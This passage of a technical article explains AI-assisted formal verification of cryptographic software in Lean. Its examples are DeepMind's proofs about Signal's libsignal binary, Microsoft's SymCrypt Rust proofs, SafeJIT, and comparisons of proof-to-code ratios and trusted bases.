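A specification of the protocol describes the same step without registers, as message number n becoming n + 1. The agents had to prove that the machine code follows the specification, which took 5.3 million lines of Lean. For the counter, this means proving that if the register holds n before the instruction, it holds n + 1 afterwards. That is true unless n is 4,294,967,295, when the register returns to 0. The proof therefore needs either an invariant that n stays below that value or earlier code that stops the conversation before n reaches it. The 32-bit message counter that Symbolic Software criticised in another library would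 have failed at this point.

Another 1.2 million lines prove that the protocol, as specified, has the security properties. Machine code that follows the specification therefore keeps messages secret.

As in the RISC-V proofs, verifying machine code takes the compiler out of the trusted base. This is especially valuable for forward secrecy, which depends on deleting old keys. If a program overwrites a key with zeros and never reads them, a compiler may remove the overwrite to save time. A proof about the source code would still hold, but the key would remain in memory. Verifying the binary can expose the problem if the specification requires the memory to be overwritten.

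Published line counts for the project differ. The summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines of proof. The text of the same announcement, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), gives over six million, which agrees with the 6.5 million total for the two parts above.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks them. People still have to read the definitions and statements that the proofs are about, since the kernel cannot check whether these describe the intended processor and the intended notion of secrecy. According to Libnanews, this trusted part is about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours, or just over three working weeks, which is feasible.

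DeepMind's agents also audited the finished work and marked 1 per cent of the codebase for a person to check. If that means 1 per cent of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines. The audit helps reviewers decide where to look, but it relies on a model's judgement, and no kernel checks whether the agents marked the right places.

### Two bugs put back

To test whether their specification was strong enough, Chaudhuri and colleagues put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. They report that, in both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

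The old code was proved insecure, although some journalists wrote only that it could not be verified. A failed proof attempt would have left open whether the code was secure. The proof of insecurity also shows that the security properties are strict enough to exclude those two bugs.

The test resembles mutation testing with only two mutants, though, both chosen by people who knew what was wrong with them, so it can't show how many other flaws the specification would let through. The proofs of the current code found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered. That is the result one would hope for from a protocol cryptographers have studied for a decade, so it is little evidence of how well the method would find unknown flaws in less carefully written software.

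### Who writes the goals

AI models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told Wired that the team did not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, because that would be like letting it take an exam it had written.

The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. In a passage that Tom's Hardware quotes, they wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code was a stress test for the published literature on the protocol. A paper can describe a key exchange in a page of symbols, but the code has to handle messages that arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. A specification that ignores those cases will not match the code.

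This limits how far the four-week figure applies to other software. Signal's protocol has public documentation, a long record of outside analysis and earlier formal proofs, and people broadly agree on what it should guarantee. The developers of an ordinary business application would first have to work out what they wanted to prove.

### What the libsignal theorem assumes

The proofs do not cover the low-level cryptography inside libsignal. According to Libnanews, contracts and assumptions represent these components. A contract for an encryption routine might require a key and a message at given addresses, and guarantee that the routine writes the correct ciphertext to another address and changes nothing else. The security proof also needs an assumption about the cipher, for instance that someone without the key can learn only the message's length from the ciphertext.

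Someone could prove a routine's contract by verifying its machine code, but nobody has proved the secrecy assumption for any cipher in everyday use. Cryptographers rely on that assumption because decades of attacks have failed. The contracts are therefore the more obvious place to look for a mistake. A fault like the hand-written substitute for an Arm instruction in libcrux, which produced wrong keys on some computers, would break a contract. The theorem would remain valid but would no longer apply to the program.

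The theorem also covers only one build of the library, for Linux on AArch64, with a small amount of code around it. The iPhone app uses a build for a different operating system, and the Android app calls the library from Java or Kotlin code that the proof does not cover. DeepMind's statement that the proofs reach "the exact code running on devices" is therefore too strong if it refers to the files on people's phones. Faults in the source code would probably show up in every build, so the proof is good evidence about the other builds, though it does not cover them.

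Most of the Signal app is outside the library, including the code that displays and stores messages, makes backups and decides which contact a key belongs to. Tom's Hardware points out that a proof like this would probably not catch an app altered to copy messages before encrypting them. Spyware on the phone has the same effect.

### Rust source code and SymCrypt

Microsoft's researchers have proved much of what DeepMind assumed, though for a different library. SymCrypt provides the cryptography in Windows and Azure, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) proved that SymCrypt's Rust versions of algorithms such as SHA-3 and ML-KEM return the results the published standards require and never stop with an error. They also found minor flaws in the deployed code.

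Their proofs start from the source code. A tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the program, and Aeneas, the translator behind the AEGIS benchmark, turns that into Lean. This function, simplified from ML-KEM, replaces x with its remainder after division by 3,329:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * 3329;
}
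```

Division is slow, so the function multiplies instead. The number 1,290,168 is 2³² / 3,329 rounded up. The `>> 32` divides by 2³² and drops the fraction. If x is 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the function leaves the correct remainder, 1,671.

`reduce` changes x in memory, which Lean's mathematical functions cannot do. Aeneas can still translate it because Rust prevents the rest of the program from reading or changing a value while a function has permission to change it. The Lean version takes the old x and returns the new one, with no memory addresses or pointers. It also marks each multiplication and subtraction as a step that may fail by overflowing.

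The theorem about `reduce` has the precondition x < 6,658, which is twice 3,329. Some limit is necessary because rounding can make the calculated quotient too large. At x = 2,173,836, the true quotient is 652 but the function calculates 653, so the subtraction would give −1, which an unsigned integer cannot hold. Anyone verifying a function that calls `reduce` must therefore prove that the argument is below 6,658. The proof of the theorem takes two lines because Lean's automation handles all the arithmetic.

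Ho and colleagues wrote the specifications to match the official standards line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare them side by side. The specifications also run as programs, which let the researchers test them on the official example inputs and outputs. Such a test would probably have exposed the rounding error in libcrux's specification. They also proved general properties of the standards, such as that the probability of ML-KEM decryption failing by chance stays below the limit the standard gives.

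SymCrypt users must trust more software than users of the verified libsignal build. Ho and colleagues list the Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas, Lean's kernel and some compiled proof tactics as trusted. They also trust their own descriptions of parts of Rust's standard library and the descriptions of special processor instructions that they copied from the manufacturers' manuals. Aeneas does not support raw pointers or concurrency, and it has only limited support for *unsafe* Rust, the part of the language without the usual memory guarantees. People have to model by hand any functions that use these features. The proofs do not cover timing leaks. SymCrypt's developers look for those in the compiled program with fuzzing and symbolic execution, which can find leaks but don't prove there are none.

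If someone verified libsignal's own low-level routines in this way, the result could replace some of DeepMind's contracts. However, a theorem about Rust source establishes a contract about machine code only if one also trusts the compiler. A public project, Signal Shot, is already taking the source-code approach for Signal itself. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean launched it in April 2026 to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. Lean's developers list Aeneas among the project's main components.

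### SafeJIT and the size of proofs

*SafeJIT* (2026) extends verification down to machine code for a program that itself generates machine code. A *just-in-time* (JIT) engine, like the one that runs JavaScript in a web browser, compiles a program while it is running. A *speculating* engine also guesses what kinds of values the program will use. If a variable has held only integers so far, the engine writes fast code for integers, plus a check that switches to slower code if the variable holds anything else. If the engine omits a necessary check, an attacker may be able to make the program treat text as a memory address.

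The engine generates code as it runs, so the theorem has to cover whatever code it might generate for any program it receives, not just one fixed sequence of instructions. The engine is itself a compiler, and such a proof removes it from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the hardware, the definition of what the input programs mean, and the model of the processor. SafeJIT's processor models are in Sail, an instruction-set description language shared by many verification projects. DeepMind's agents wrote their own description of AArch64, in which an error is more likely to go unnoticed because the description has fewer users.

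SafeJIT has about 485,000 lines of Lean and 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of roughly 75 to 1, up from 45 to 1 in its first version. The table compares SafeJIT with three other projects.

| Project | Program, lines | Proof, lines | Lines of proof per line of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 (C) | 165,000 | 19 |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 (Rust) | 237,000 | 14 |
| Keel | 4,757 (a C-like language) | about 67,000 | 14 |
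| SafeJIT | 6,500 (C) | 485,000 | 75 |

The seL4 figures come from *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) and cover only the proofs that the code follows its specification. The SymCrypt figure covers the whole Lean development, including the specifications. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for the small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Each program comes with a proof, which the kernel only has to check. Keel's proofs cover the resources the checker uses as well as its results.

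A higher ratio does not mean a better guarantee. SymCrypt's ratio is low partly because Rust's rules and the trusted translation remove all need to reason about pointers, whereas a proof about machine code has to include that reasoning. Models also tend to write long proofs, and the property being proved makes surprisingly little difference to their length. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports that the RISC-V proofs of crash-freedom are typically about 600,000 lines for each entry point.

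The ratios give a rough idea of how much software such methods could cover. DeepMind's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. That many lines would cover about 460,000 lines of source code at SymCrypt's ratio and about 87,000 at SafeJIT's. The Linux kernel has some 26 million lines, so verifying it would take between about 360 million and 2 billion lines of proof. The lower figure is twice the 180 million lines that Claude wrote for the 239 entry points of the 123 open-source libraries, so the volume of text no longer rules out very large projects.

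These estimates assume that proofs grow in proportion to programs, which is probably too optimistic. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Engineers can avoid some of this growth by dividing a system into components with short specifications and proving each one separately. That is harder for a property like secrecy, because a single component that leaks a key breaks secrecy for the whole system.

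When software changes, its proofs may also have to be redone. After seL4's developers added one feature to the kernel, redoing the proof took about a person-year. Agents have greatly reduced this work. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, write and verify an entire additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. They do not treat the difference as a measure of productivity, because their tools and the models both changed during the project.

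Proofs about binaries need repair more often than proofs about source code, because a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same. To keep the proof current, someone would have to run the agents again for each release of libsignal. Google has not disclosed what the first run cost. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can scale to all the world's software.
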